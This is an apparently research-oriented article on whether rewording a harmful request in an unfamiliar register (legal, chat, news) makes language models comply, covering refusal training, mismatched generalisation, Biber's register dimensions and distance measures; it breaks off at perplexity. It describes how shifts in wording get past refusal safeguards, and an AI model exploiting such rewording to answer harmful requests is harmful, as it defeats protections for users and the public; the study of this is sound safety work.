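# Does the distance between a request's register and a model's training data predict when refusal fails?

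## What are register and refusal training, and how might they be connected?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies that build assistants on such models train them to carry out ordinary requests and to refuse harmful ones, such as a request for help with a violent crime. A model that refuses a request in one wording sometimes complies with it in another, and this can happen even when the user isn't trying to defeat the safeguard. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, hypothesize that everyday shifts in language, like the one between a news article and a text message to a friend, can change how a model responds. Linguists call such a shift a change of register, and have measured registers in large collections of text for decades. If refusal failures correlate with those measurements, a developer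 could predict some of the failures from text alone.

### Register and its neighbours

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation and a purpose. Here is one harmless request in three of them:

- a chat message: "hey can you move your car off mill st before 8 tues? they're resurfacing it"
- a legal notice: "The registered keeper of any vehicle on Mill Street shall remove the said vehicle no later than 08:00 on Tuesday 4 June, whereupon resurfacing works will commence."
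- a newspaper sentence: "The council has asked Mill Street residents to move their cars before 8 a.m. on Tuesday, when resurfacing begins."

Most readers could tell a conversation from a news report without being told the source. Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* describes a register by its situation, the words and structures common in it, and the functions that connect the two. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are talking directly to each other. These features are rare in news because a reporter addresses nobody in particular and usually leaves personal feelings out. Both registers use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions. Hardly any register has a feature all to itself, so measuring register means counting many features together, as Biber's multidimensional analysis does.

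Registers can also be defined broadly or narrowly. Academic prose is a register, and so are medical research articles and the methods sections within them. Biber and Conrad hold that no single level of generality is correct and that the choice depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher has to choose a level before measuring the distance between two registers.

The linguist M. A. K. Halliday split the situation into three parts, which *The Notion of "Context" in Language Education* (1991) glosses as what's going on, who is taking part, and where the language comes in. Field is the activity and its subject matter, here clearing a street for roadworks. Tenor is the relationship between the people involved: two neighbours in the chat message, an authority and the people under it in the notice, and a reporter and the public in the newspaper. Mode is the part that language plays in the situation,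 including whether it is spoken or written. The chat message is half of a quick exchange, while the notice is a document with legal force.

Halliday adds that wording can create a situation as well as be shaped by one. For example, someone who says on a clear day that there was a flash of lightning has begun to tell a story. This matters for language models because the real situation of a prompt hardly varies (a person is typing to an assistant), and the text is often the model's only information about it. A prompt worded like a statute or a front-page story presents the model with a different situation from the user's actual one.

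Four other kinds of variation are easy to confuse with register. One is style, which here means a way of wording a text that can vary within one register. The chat message could be polite, curt or frightened and still be a chat message. The line between style and register is partly a convention. Biber and Conrad use "style" more narrowly, for the aesthetic preferences of an author or period, which they say have no function in the situation. Matthiessen disagrees in *Registerial cartography*, arguing that aesthetic preferences have functions too, and treats style as a form of register variation.

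Matthiessen quotes Halliday as saying that "the dialect you speak is a function of who you are", whereas register depends on what you are doing with language at the time. A neighbour from Glasgow and one from Atlanta would word the chat message differently, but both would be writing chat. Halliday observed that people often change dialect when they change register, because the standard dialect tends to go with writing and formal education. A measure of register will therefore pick up some dialect as well.

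Language is the easiest to separate from register, because a legal notice in French is still a legal notice. Topic is harder to separate because, although chat messages about a lost dog and a parked car share a register, subject matter is part of what Halliday calls field, and some topics appear mostly in certain registers.

Published research does not distinguish between these terms. In *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, Argamon (2019) complains that work on language software often uses "register", "genre" and "text type" interchangeably and takes its categories from whatever labels come with a text collection. A safety study that reports an effect of "style" or "register" may therefore have varied either or both, and readers can tell which only by checking its prompts.

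### How a model learns to refuse

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The text includes chat, statutes, journalism and most other kinds of writing. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that any such collection samples some variety of language, and that a model trained on it models that variety, whether or not its developers know which one.

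Post-training comes next and uses far less data. This includes instruction data, which teaches the model to carry out ordinary requests, and safety training data, which teaches it to refuse harmful ones. The model learns partly by imitating suitable answers to example requests. It also learns from preferences, where people compare possible answers and training makes the model more likely to give the ones they scored higher. According to *SG-Bench* (2024), a test of how well safety training carries over to new tasks, developers generally do their safety training at the preference stage, by adding judgements about harmlessness, although Meta also used written demonstrations of safe answers for Llama 2.

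Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Mood Matters* that safety examples make up only a tenth of the Tulu-SFT-Mix, an openly published set of post-training examples. A model trained on this set has been pretrained on the whole range of written English, but it is taught to refuse in a minority of the examples from a much shorter stage.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) defines refusal as rejecting the task or offering a safe alternative. In safety training data, refusals often take a stock form. The examples in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) pair a refusal statement, such as "Regrettably, I cannot assist with this type of request", with a reason. An answer that is harmless only because the model misread the request is not a refusal. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers safety in African languages, applies the same rule in its grading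 instructions. An incoherent or off-topic reply to a harmful request gets a low safety mark even if it contains nothing dangerous, and a vague warning is not enough by itself.

Refusal has to work on requests that were not in the training data. *SG-Bench* notes that safety training data cannot cover every type of prompt a model will meet in use, so developers rely on the model to learn a general rule from particular cases. But a finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose every harmful request in the training data is a blunt command. Then "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests that are blunt commands" fit the data equally well. The two rules give different results only when someone phrases a harmful request in another way.

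Refusal can also generalize too far, so that models refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. The wording of the training examples, and not just their content, can affect this. In one experiment in *Refuse without Refusal*, researchers replaced a single boilerplate refusal sentence in the training data with fifteen differently worded ones and left the reasons for refusing unchanged. The retrained models complied with more of the requests that only look harmful, but still with fewer than models trained on the reasons alone, with no refusal statement.

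### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of why safety training fails. It studies GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models in spring 2023, and proposes two causes.

They called the first mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training did not cover. If a request comes in a form that pretraining and instruction data have prepared the model for but safety data have not, the model may do the task instead of refusing. If no stage of training had prepared it for that form, it would be unable to help with any request, harmful or not.

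The second cause is competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. If a request is worded so that refusing it would go against much of what the first two kinds of training rewarded, the model may answer it. Wei and colleagues attributed this problem more to the training objective than to the data or the model's size. Their example was InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, whose safety training included terms that kept it close to its pretrained behaviour. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same conflict from the developer's side: standard methods combine several kinds of human judgement into a single score, and giving safety more weight tends to make the model refuse too much.

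They argued that neither problem would go away as models grew. They found that a larger model could follow some unfamiliar kinds of input that a smaller one could not, but with weaker safeguards. They acknowledged that their evidence for the two causes was indirect, because they could not inspect the training of commercial models. The models are now three years out of date, but researchers still use the first idea in particular. Klerings and colleagues, working with open models and published post-training data, conclude that models learn to refuse requests in the grammatical forms they see during the short post-training stage, despite the variety of forms in pretraining.

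Mismatched generalisation is easy to describe in linguistic terms. If every collection of texts represents some variety of language, as Grieve and colleagues maintain, then a set of safety examples does too, and probably a narrow one. Refusal should be most reliable for requests written in that variety. Older language software offers a precedent. Argamon notes that differences in register between training and test texts often affect how well programs label parts of speech or parse sentences. The analogy is imperfect because a parser simply gets worse at parsing an unfamiliar register, whereas refusal fails harmfully only if the model gets worse at refusing but can still answer.

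### The distance hypothesis

The idea under test is that harmful compliance rises with register distance from the safety training data when meaning is held fixed. Register distance measures how far the grammatical and stylistic features of a text, or set of texts, are from those of a reference corpus, here the safety training data. The harmful compliance rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer.

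In symbols, let *S* be a model's safety training data, and let *a* and *b* be two ways of wording the same set of harmful requests. Write *d*(*a*, *S*) for the register distance of the first wording from *S*, and *H*(*a*) for the harmful compliance rate it produces. The hypothesis is that, on average over many pairs of wordings,

if *d*(*b*, *S*) > *d*(*a*, *S*), then *H*(*b*) > *H*(*a*).

This claim is only about order, so the rise could be steep or gentle, and gradual or sudden.

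The condition "with meaning held fixed" is hard to satisfy strictly. Dialects are mostly different ways of saying the same thing, but Matthiessen treats register as variation in meaning first and wording second, with no constant underneath. In the three sentences about Mill Street, the chat message is a request, the notice is a command, and the newspaper sentence is a report of someone else's request. Matthiessen's classification of activities even puts regulating people and reporting events in different fields. Requiring identical meaning would therefore make the hypothesis untestable. A reasonable looser standard is that the same harmful information would satisfy every version of the request.

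Under the hypothesis, harmful answers should also become rarer again when a register is so far from what the model knows that it can no longer understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects* audited 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four smaller models and found that only 40% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. In larger models, genuine refusal was the most common category in every language. A low harmful compliance rate in a distant register is therefore evidence against the hypothesis only if the model understood the request and refused it.

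Three results would count against the hypothesis that distance predicts when refusal fails. The model might refuse distant wordings as reliably as near ones, which would mean that its refusal training had generalised well past its own register. It would be worse for the hypothesis if refusal failed more often on wordings close to the safety data than on remote ones. Finally, if two registers were equally far from the safety data but one broke refusal much more often, something other than distance would be at least partly responsible, even if the overall trend fitted the hypothesis. Competing objectives are an obvious possible cause. A prompt worded like an official inquiry might get an answer because instruction training rewards helpful responses to that kind of request, however near or far its grammar is from the safety data.

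Mismatched generalisation also predicts that adding safety examples in a distant register should reduce harmful compliance in that register, because the examples shorten the distance. Testing this requires retraining the model, since a correlation cannot show it. If harmful compliance did not fall after retraining, distance would at best be a marker for some other cause.

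## How do corpus linguists measure register?

Testing the distance hypothesis requires a measure of how far apart two wordings are. The usual starting point is multidimensional analysis, which Douglas Biber introduced in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). It counts dozens of grammatical features across a collection of texts, groups the features that vary together into dimensions, and scores each text on those dimensions. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Biber built the original dimensions from texts in 23 registers of English, and uses the same features to compare people's writing with that of language models.

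### From a text to a score

A program first labels every word with its part of speech, then applies rules to find 67 features. These include word classes, such as nouns or second-person pronouns, and constructions, such as passives or the missing "that" in "I think she left". The rules also have to cover many small ambiguities. In *Linguistic Features*, for example, Le Foll adapts one of Biber's rules so that "far" counts as a place reference only if it isn't part of a time expression ("so far") or an emphatic ("far better").

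The program then converts each count into a rate per 1,000 words so that texts of different lengths can be compared. The exceptions are average word length and the type/token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. These two are measured on their own scales.

Adding these rates together as they stand would let common features swamp rare ones, since nearly any text has far more nouns than contractions. The next step is therefore to standardise them. If *x* is a feature's rate in one text, and *m* and *s* are its mean and standard deviation across the reference corpus, then its standardised value is

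*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*.

According to the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores*, standardizing the feature frequencies gives every feature equal weight. A value of +1 means that the feature is one standard deviation more frequent than average.

The main statistical step is factor analysis, which finds groups of features whose rates correlate across texts. If texts with many contractions also tend to have many second-person pronouns and few nouns, a single underlying factor can account for all three. Each feature gets a loading on each factor, which shows the strength and direction of their relationship. On Biber's first factor, contractions load at 0.90 and nouns at −0.80, so texts with many of one usually have few of the other. Analysts ignore weak loadings, and the weakest in Biber's published list is 0.35.

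A linguist then interprets each factor by asking what its features have in common. *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from Biber's book, states that this step assumes features occur together because they share a communicative function. A factor named for its function is called a dimension.

Finally, each text gets a dimension score. The simplest version is the sum of *z* over the features with positive loadings, minus the sum over those with negative loadings. *Multi-Dimensional Analysis*, an online tutorial, calculates scores this way. Nieth and colleagues instead describe multiplying each feature by its published loading before adding, so that features closely tied to the dimension count for more. The two versions produce scores on different scales, so it is hard to compare a study's scores with any other's without knowing which version it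 used.

A later study can score new texts on Biber's dimensions without repeating the factor analysis, as long as it extracts the features in the same way.

### The six dimensions

| Dimension | Features at the positive pole | Features at the negative pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved vs informational | Verbs of thinking and feeling, omitted "that", contractions, present tense, first- and second-person pronouns, "not", hedges, emphatics, questions | Nouns, long words, prepositions, varied vocabulary, adjectives before nouns |
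| 2. Narrative vs non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns, perfect aspect ("had gone"), verbs of saying | None of its own |
| 3. Explicit vs situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", phrases joined by "and", nominalisations such as "development" | Adverbs of time and place, other adverbs |
| 4. Overt persuasion vs neutral exposition | Infinitives, "will" and "would", "must" and "should", verbs of urging, "if" clauses | None of its own |
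| 5. Abstract vs non-abstract | Passives, past participial clauses, linking words such as "therefore" | None of its own |
| 6. On-line elaboration vs integrated information | "That" clauses after verbs and adjectives, demonstratives such as "this" | None of its own |

"On-line" in the sixth dimension means produced in real time, as speech is. A seventh factor has only the verbs "seem" and "appear", and researchers usually leave it out. On the four dimensions without negative features, a text scores low only because it lacks the positive ones. Present-tense verbs, for example, are common in non-narrative texts, but they count only toward the first dimension.

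The first dimension has 28 features, far more than any other, and it separates the chat message about Mill Street from the legal notice about as well as a reader would. Clarke and Grieve (2019) note in *Stylistic variation on the Donald Trump Twitter account* that a similar contrast, between conversational and literate language, has consistently been the most important dimension across a wide range of languages and varieties.

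### A worked example

Here are two wordings of one harmless request, each 20 words long:

- casual: "I don't think my tomatoes get the water they need. Can you tell me how often I should water them?"
- formal: "Please provide guidance on the correct frequency of irrigation for a domestic tomato crop with visible symptoms of insufficient water."

The table uses seven of the first dimension's 28 features. The means and standard deviations are round numbers invented for the example. Each cell for a wording gives the raw count, the rate per 1,000 words and the standardised value.

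| Feature | Mean (SD) | Casual | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions (+) | 10 (20) | 1 → 50 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 → −0.5 |
| Verbs of thinking (+) | 20 (10) | 1 → 50 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 → −2.0 |
| First-person pronouns (+) | 25 (25) | 4 → 200 → 7.0 | 0 → 0 → −1.0 |
| Second-person pronouns (+) | 10 (20) | 1 → 50 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 → −0.5 |
| Nouns (−) | 180 (40) | 2 → 100 → −2.0 | 6 → 300 → 3.0 |
| Prepositions (−) | 100 (25) | 0 → 0 → −4.0 | 5 → 250 → 6.0 |
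| Adjectives before nouns (−) | 60 (20) | 0 → 0 → −3.0 | 4 → 200 → 7.0 |

The noun count excludes "irrigation" because Biber treats nominalisations as a separate feature. The casual wording's positive features add up to 14 and its negative ones to −9, so its score is 14 − (−9) = 23. The formal wording's score is −4 − 16 = −20. Weighting each value by Biber's loadings would make the scores roughly 17 and −12. The casual wording is more involved on either calculation, as expected.

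But the individual values are absurd. The casual wording is seven standard deviations above average in first-person pronouns and the formal wording is seven above average in adjectives, although both are ordinary sentences.

### Why short prompts are a problem

These rates are unstable in short texts, where a single contraction in 20 words becomes a rate of 50 per 1,000. If the gardener had written "do not" instead of "don't", the casual score would have fallen from 23 to about 20.

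If a person uses contractions at a steady rate of 15 per 1,000 words, and each word is an independent draw, about 74% of that person's 20-word messages will contain no contractions. The rest will have a rate of at least 50 per 1,000, so no message of that length can show the true rate. The standard deviation of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate per word and *n* is the number of words. That is about 27 per 1,000 for a 20-word message, nearly twice the true rate, and about 6 per 1,000 for a 400-word text. Words in real text aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

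Clarke and Grieve had the same problem with tweets, which averaged 17 words in their collection. They put the usual minimum for multidimensional analysis at 500 or 1,000 words. Nieth and colleagues say that the features become stable from 400 tokens (roughly words), and cut all their texts to about that length. Their stability experiments varied the number of texts, not the length of each, so 400 is better treated as a working convention than a measured threshold. Nearly all the single-sentence requests that researchers use to test refusal are far shorter than any of these minimums.

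One remedy is pooling, or joining many short texts and scoring them as one. Pooling twenty 20-word prompts gives 400 words, and pooling fifty gives 1,000. Clarke and Grieve accept pooling when researchers combine texts in a principled way, but note that it hides all variation between the individual texts. That may be acceptable for a first test of the distance hypothesis, because the harmful compliance rate is also calculated over a set of prompts. A researcher could pool all the prompts in one wording and compare their score with their compliance rate. Pooling can't help explain why a model refused some prompts in the set and answered others.

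Clarke and Grieve keep the texts separate and record only whether each feature is present in a text, so one contraction counts the same as three. Factor analysis doesn't suit yes-or-no data, so they use multiple correspondence analysis, which survey researchers often use to group people who gave similar answers. Here each text is like a respondent and each feature like a question.

Clarke and Grieve first tried this in *Dimensions of Abusive Language on Twitter* (2017), with 1,486 racist or sexist tweets and 81 features. The later study covered 21,739 tweets from Trump's account and 63 features that each occurred in at least 5% of the tweets. In both, the strongest dimension mostly reflected text length, because a longer text has more chances to contain any given feature. It had a correlation with word count of 0.72 in the first study and 0.87 in the second. They set that dimension aside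 and interpreted the rest. In the Trump study, the next four were only weakly related to length (correlations below 0.15), and one of them ran from conversational to formal, much like Biber's first dimension.

Length matters just as much for matched prompts. The legal notice about Mill Street is nearly twice as long as the chat message, so a researcher who ignored length could mistake a difference in length for one in register.

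The method also works on conversation. *The Feature Sets and Decisions for Pooling*, an appendix that applies it to single conversational turns, compares deleting rare features with merging them into broader ones. For the most part, the choice made little difference to where the turns fell on at least the first ten dimensions. This is encouraging because a chatbot prompt is also a single turn. But the dimensions depend on the texts analysed, so the positions of safety prompts on the Trump dimensions wouldn't mean much. It would be better to analyse the prompts together with a sample of the model's training data.

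### Tools, and languages other than English

Biber's own tagging program isn't publicly available, according to *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, but the 1988 book describes its rules in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Nini rebuilt it as the Multidimensional Analysis Tagger, a free program that places a text on Biber's dimensions and identifies the closest text type. Nieth and colleagues used pybiber, an open-source package that measures the same 67 features.

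Speed matters when the texts are a model's training data. Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present two tools in *Neurobiber*. BiberPlus applies hand-written rules for 96 features, Biber's 67 and some newer ones. Neurobiber is a neural network trained to predict BiberPlus's output, and it runs about 56 times as fast as an earlier open-source tagger. They estimate that Neurobiber could process 1.1 trillion tokens of web text in about two weeks on eight graphics processors, while the earlier tagger would take more than two years.

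Neurobiber reports only whether each feature is present in a stretch of text, and its training examples were 100 tokens long. This suits prompts better than a rate per 1,000 words does, but a 60-word prompt will still tend to contain more features than a 15-word one. Neurobiber scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed features with false alarms, but this score reflects agreement with BiberPlus rather than with human judgement. Neurobiber will therefore have learned any mistake that BiberPlus makes consistently.

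Different taggers give somewhat different counts. According to Lancaster University's guide to its own analysis tool, full comparability with Biber's dimensions would require Biber's tagger. Nieth and colleagues discarded the existing part-of-speech labels in a corpus of conversation and retagged it to avoid a bias between that corpus and the others. Anyone who measures the distance from a prompt to training data should likewise run both through the same tool. Informal spelling is also a problem, because a message like "before 8 tues?" could easily confuse a tagger meant for edited prose. Clarke and Grieve used a tagger designed for Twitter because it copes with non-standard spelling and grammar.

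Biber's dimensions describe English only. Linguists have carried out separate analyses of Korean, Somali, Spanish and Tuvaluan, among others, and the Czech one has already served in research on language models. Its source is Koditex, a nine-million-word collection of written, spoken and online Czech. The analysis yields eight dimensions, which Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, list by their poles:

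- dynamic or static
- spontaneous or prepared
- more or less cohesive
- on many themes or on one
- more or less marked for an addressee
- general or particular
- forward-looking or backward-looking
- attitudinal or factual

Some of these dimensions resemble Biber's, but they come from different features in different texts, so a score of 5 on a Czech dimension can't be compared with a score of 5 on an English one. The method can measure how far a Czech request is from other Czech texts, but not how far Czech is from English. For many low-resource languages, no such analysis exists.

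### Criticisms of the method

One objection is that the dimensions depend on which features the analyst counts. A team including the psychologist Arthur Graesser reanalysed Biber's own texts with 236 features, many of which measure how well the parts of a text connect. The team also found six dimensions, but they were mostly different ones, such as whether a text keeps to one topic. Only the contrast between narrative and non-narrative clearly matches one of Biber's.

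Defenders can reply that other researchers using similar features have also found Biber's original dimensions. Argamon says they have emerged from diverse corpora since 1988. In a large collection of web texts, Alkiek and colleagues found something close to Biber's first dimension, the contrast between involved and informational language. Their other dimensions sometimes merged ones that Biber had kept separate, and narrative and persuasive features often clustered together. On this evidence, the first dimension is well supported and the others are less so. A distance calculated from all the features, without reducing them to dimensions, would avoid part of the problem, although someone would still have to choose the features.

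Another complaint, which Argamon notes, is that most applications consider only local grammar and vocabulary and ignore how a text is organised as a whole. Biber's definitions offer a reply, since they assign organisation to genre and identify register by grammar. That is a fair answer for a linguist but less helpful to a safety researcher, because a model may well respond to the layout of a request or the order of its parts, and the score would capture neither.

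The names of the dimensions are also open to dispute, since they rest on a judgement about what a group of features is for. The names don't affect the calculated distance between two texts, but they do affect how people read the results, and people sometimes apply them wrongly. For example, the table in Milička and colleagues' study lists situation-dependent reference as the positive pole of the third dimension, whereas Biber's loadings make it the negative one.

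Measuring register also raises statistical problems, because many linguistic features are absent from most texts and frequent in a few, and automatic counts contain errors. *Methodology* (2024), a chapter of the book *Textbook English*, sets out a modified procedure that checks the reliability of the counts and handles skewed features. Studies of language models seldom report checking the reliability of their counts.

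### What the method shows about model-written text

Linguists have begun to apply these measurements to text that language models write. Nieth and colleagues gave seven open models a description of a situation, such as who was talking and about what, and asked for a suitable text. They covered five registers: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. In each register, they compared 600 texts from each model with 600 by people, using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of texts are across all 67 features. In every case the model's texts were further from the human ones than two samples of human texts were from each other. Larger models' texts weren't reliably closer to the human ones, and the ranking of the models changed with the register.

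The gap was widest in conversation, where every model's text was less involved than human text. Across all five registers, the models used longer words and, with few exceptions, more nominalisations and adjectives and fewer past-tense verbs. A simple classifier using only the 67 features distinguished human from model text with 92% accuracy for how-to articles and 99% for conversation. Giving the models up to three human examples to imitate usually made only a small difference.

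Milička and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of a human text, asked for a continuation in the same style, and compared it with what the human author had written next. In English, most models' continuations were less involved and more informational than the human author's, though some combinations of model and settings stayed close to the original. They also found a shift on the third dimension, but its direction is uncertain because of the reversed label.

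This design also shows how much people drift. On average, the second part of a human text scored 1.5 points lower on the first dimension than the first part, so even one author's register isn't constant within a text. The size of the models' drift is harder to judge because Milička and colleagues express it in multiples of a standard error. The standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so a large multiple can correspond to a modest change in style.

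Post-training may partly explain the gap between model and human writing. Nieth and colleagues cite earlier work in which a version of Llama without instruction tuning was much closer to human writing than the tuned version. In their own study, Apertus, with about 4 million tuning examples, was closer to human writing than Llama 3.3, with over 10 million, in four of five registers. This second comparison is weak evidence by itself because the two models differ in many other ways. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the gaps may have changed since.

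People are poor at spotting these differences without practice. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants began with mistaken ideas about how rigid the model's style would be, and those who received no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Feedback after each pair improved accuracy.

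This matters for safety experiments because researchers often have a language model write the alternative versions of a request. If models write chat messages that are less involved than real ones, as they do with conversation, then a test labelled "chat" covers a smaller shift in register than real chat would. Scoring the pooled prompts alongside a sample of real chat would show how much smaller.

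## How can the distance from a request to training data be measured?

Multidimensional analysis gives each text a position among other texts. To test the distance hypothesis, a researcher must also measure how far that position is from a model's safety training data. Most formulas for this distance come from research on domain adaptation, which tries to make software trained on one kind of text work on another. *Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) surveys more than a dozen of them.

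Some of these formulas compare two sets of texts, such as all the prompts in one wording and all the safety examples. Others can score a single prompt. A developer would need the second kind to find out which individual requests might get past refusal.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two lists of proportions, such as the shares of different words or grammatical features in two sets of texts. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one list, *M*, describes texts that actually follow another, *P*:

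KL(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *M*(*x*)]

The sum runs over every feature *x*. Used alone, this formula breaks down if a feature occurs in *P* but never in *M*, and swapping the two lists changes the answer. The Jensen-Shannon version avoids both problems by comparing each list with the average of the two:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

Suppose a researcher counts only contractions and nominalisations. A set of chat messages has 80% contractions and 20% nominalisations, and the safety data have 20% and 80%, so the average is 50% of each. For the chat messages, the sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278. The safety data give the same sum because their shares are reversed, so the divergence is 0.278 bits. With logarithms to base 2, the measure runs from 0 to 1, as *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion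 Uncertainty* (2026) notes, and it reaches 1 only when the two sets have no features in common. With natural logarithms, the same case gives 0.193.

The measure is unreliable for texts that contain few of these features. A prompt from the chat set might contain only five, and there is a 33% chance that all five would be contractions. The prompt's divergence from the chat set would then be 0.108, more than a third of the divergence between chat and safety data. The formula also ignores how features combine within texts. A set in which half the texts had only contractions and half had only nominalisations would look the same as a set in which every text had equal numbers of both.

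### Proxy A-distance

Another way to compare two sets is to train a classifier to guess which set a text came from, then test it on new texts. If ε is the share of wrong guesses, the proxy A-distance is

*d* = 2(1 − 2ε)

With sets of equal size, random guessing gives an error of 50% and a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives a distance of 2. A classifier with a 10% error gives 2(1 − 2 × 0.1) = 1.6. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 in front and would report 0.8, so it helps to check the scale before comparing studies.

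The classifier also gives each text a probability, which can serve as a score for a single prompt. Translation researchers have used such scores to select training sentences.

The main weakness of this measure is that it cannot exceed 2, so it can barely rank the most distant wordings. The classifier that Nieth and colleagues trained to distinguish human from model text was 92% accurate for how-to articles and 98.8% accurate for conversation, which corresponds to distances of 1.68 and 1.95. Two sets of text that differed far more than human and model conversation could score only slightly higher. A powerful classifier may also rely on a trivial difference. If every safety example ended with a full stop and the new prompts didn't, the distance would be close to 2 whatever the register.

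This distance has a theorem behind it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the errors that a classifier makes on a new kind of text, assuming that some classifier could do well on both kinds. *Beyond H-Divergence* (2020) writes the bound as

*R*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *R*ₛ(*h*) + *d*(*S*, *T*) + β

Here *R*ₛ(*h*) is the error rate of a classifier *h* on the source *S*, the kind of text it learned from, and *R*ₜ(*h*) is its error rate on the target *T*, the new kind. β is the combined error of the best single classifier for both. The distance *d* is the H-divergence, which *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes as how well a given class of classifiers can tell source texts from target texts. Researchers generally cannot estimate it exactly, so they use the proxy A-distance instead.

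The theorem applies to refusal if we treat refusing as classifying requests as harmful or harmless. The source is then the safety training data, and the target is a new wording. If the model refuses reliably on its safety data, and both the distance and β are small, it must also refuse reliably in the new wording. But the theorem doesn't imply that refusal fails when the distance is large. At a distance of 1.6 the right-hand side is above 1, and no error rate can exceed 1, so the bound allows anything from perfect refusal to none. Only experiments can support the claim that refusal fails at large distances.

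### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on the similarity between pairs of texts. If texts resemble others in their own set more than they resemble texts in the other set, the two sets differ. In its squared form,

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* and *x*′ are texts from one set, *y* and *y*′ are texts from the other, and *k* is a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two texts into a similarity. A common choice is exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²). This equals 1 for texts with identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth σ. If the average similarity is 0.7 within each set and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6. If it is 0.7 everywhere, MMD² is 0.

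Nieth and colleagues apply this formula to grammar. They represent each text by how often it uses each of Biber's features, and standardise these rates with the mean and standard deviation of the full human corpus for that register. They set the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of human texts and calculate MMD² between 600 human texts and 600 texts from a model.

Two random samples of the same corpus never match exactly, so MMD² is hard to interpret without a noise baseline. Nieth and colleagues measured this baseline by repeatedly drawing two non-overlapping samples of 600 texts from the same human corpus and calculating MMD² between them. The conversation corpus has only about 1,200 texts, so its samples were the two halves of the corpus. The upper end of the 95% range was about 0.0025 in every register, so a larger value between human and model texts is unlikely to be due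 to chance.

Part of the baseline comes from the formula itself. The averages within each set include every text's comparison with itself, which always equals 1. This raises MMD², but by less as the sets grow: the effect is 12 times as large with 50 texts per set as with 600. Nieth and colleagues found that MMD² between human samples fell sharply as the samples grew from 50 to 400 texts, and only slowly after that. A researcher who compares several wordings should therefore use the same number of texts for each, and a baseline calculated with that number.

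To apply the procedure to refusal, the researcher would replace the human corpus with the requests in the safety training data, and the model's texts with the prompts in one wording. Splitting the safety requests at random would supply the baseline. Short prompts are again the obstacle, because making 600 texts of 400 words from 20-word prompts would take 12,000 prompts, and a test set of 300 would yield only 15 such texts. In practice, the researcher would have to accept a noisier baseline or record only whether each feature is present, as Clarke and Grieve did with tweets.

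MMD values are comparable only if they are computed with the same features, standardisation and bandwidth. They also don't show which features differ, so Nieth and colleagues had to examine the dimension scores and individual features to find out.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance can score a single prompt. If *x* is the prompt's list of feature values, μ is the average list in the reference corpus, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together, then

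*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)]

The result is roughly the number of standard deviations between the prompt and the centre of the corpus, adjusted for correlations between features. Suppose contractions and second-person pronouns have a correlation of 0.8. A prompt that is two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. A prompt that is two above in contractions and two below in pronouns has a distance of 6.3, because that combination is rare. Straight-line distance would be 2.8 for both prompts. The adjustment suits register well because Biber's method also depends on which features occur together.

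The adjustment requires a lot of data because the covariance matrix for 67 features has 2,278 distinct entries to estimate. The estimates are poor for features that most texts lack. Using the six dimension scores instead would reduce the number of entries to 21 but lose some detail.

The formula also assumes that the reference corpus has one centre. If a safety set consisted almost entirely of one-line commands and long role-play scenarios, a prompt halfway between them would get a low distance despite resembling neither. Very short prompts can also distort the distance, because a single extreme value could dominate it. The request about tomatoes, for example, was seven standard deviations above average in first-person pronouns.

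### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how improbable a whole text is for the model:

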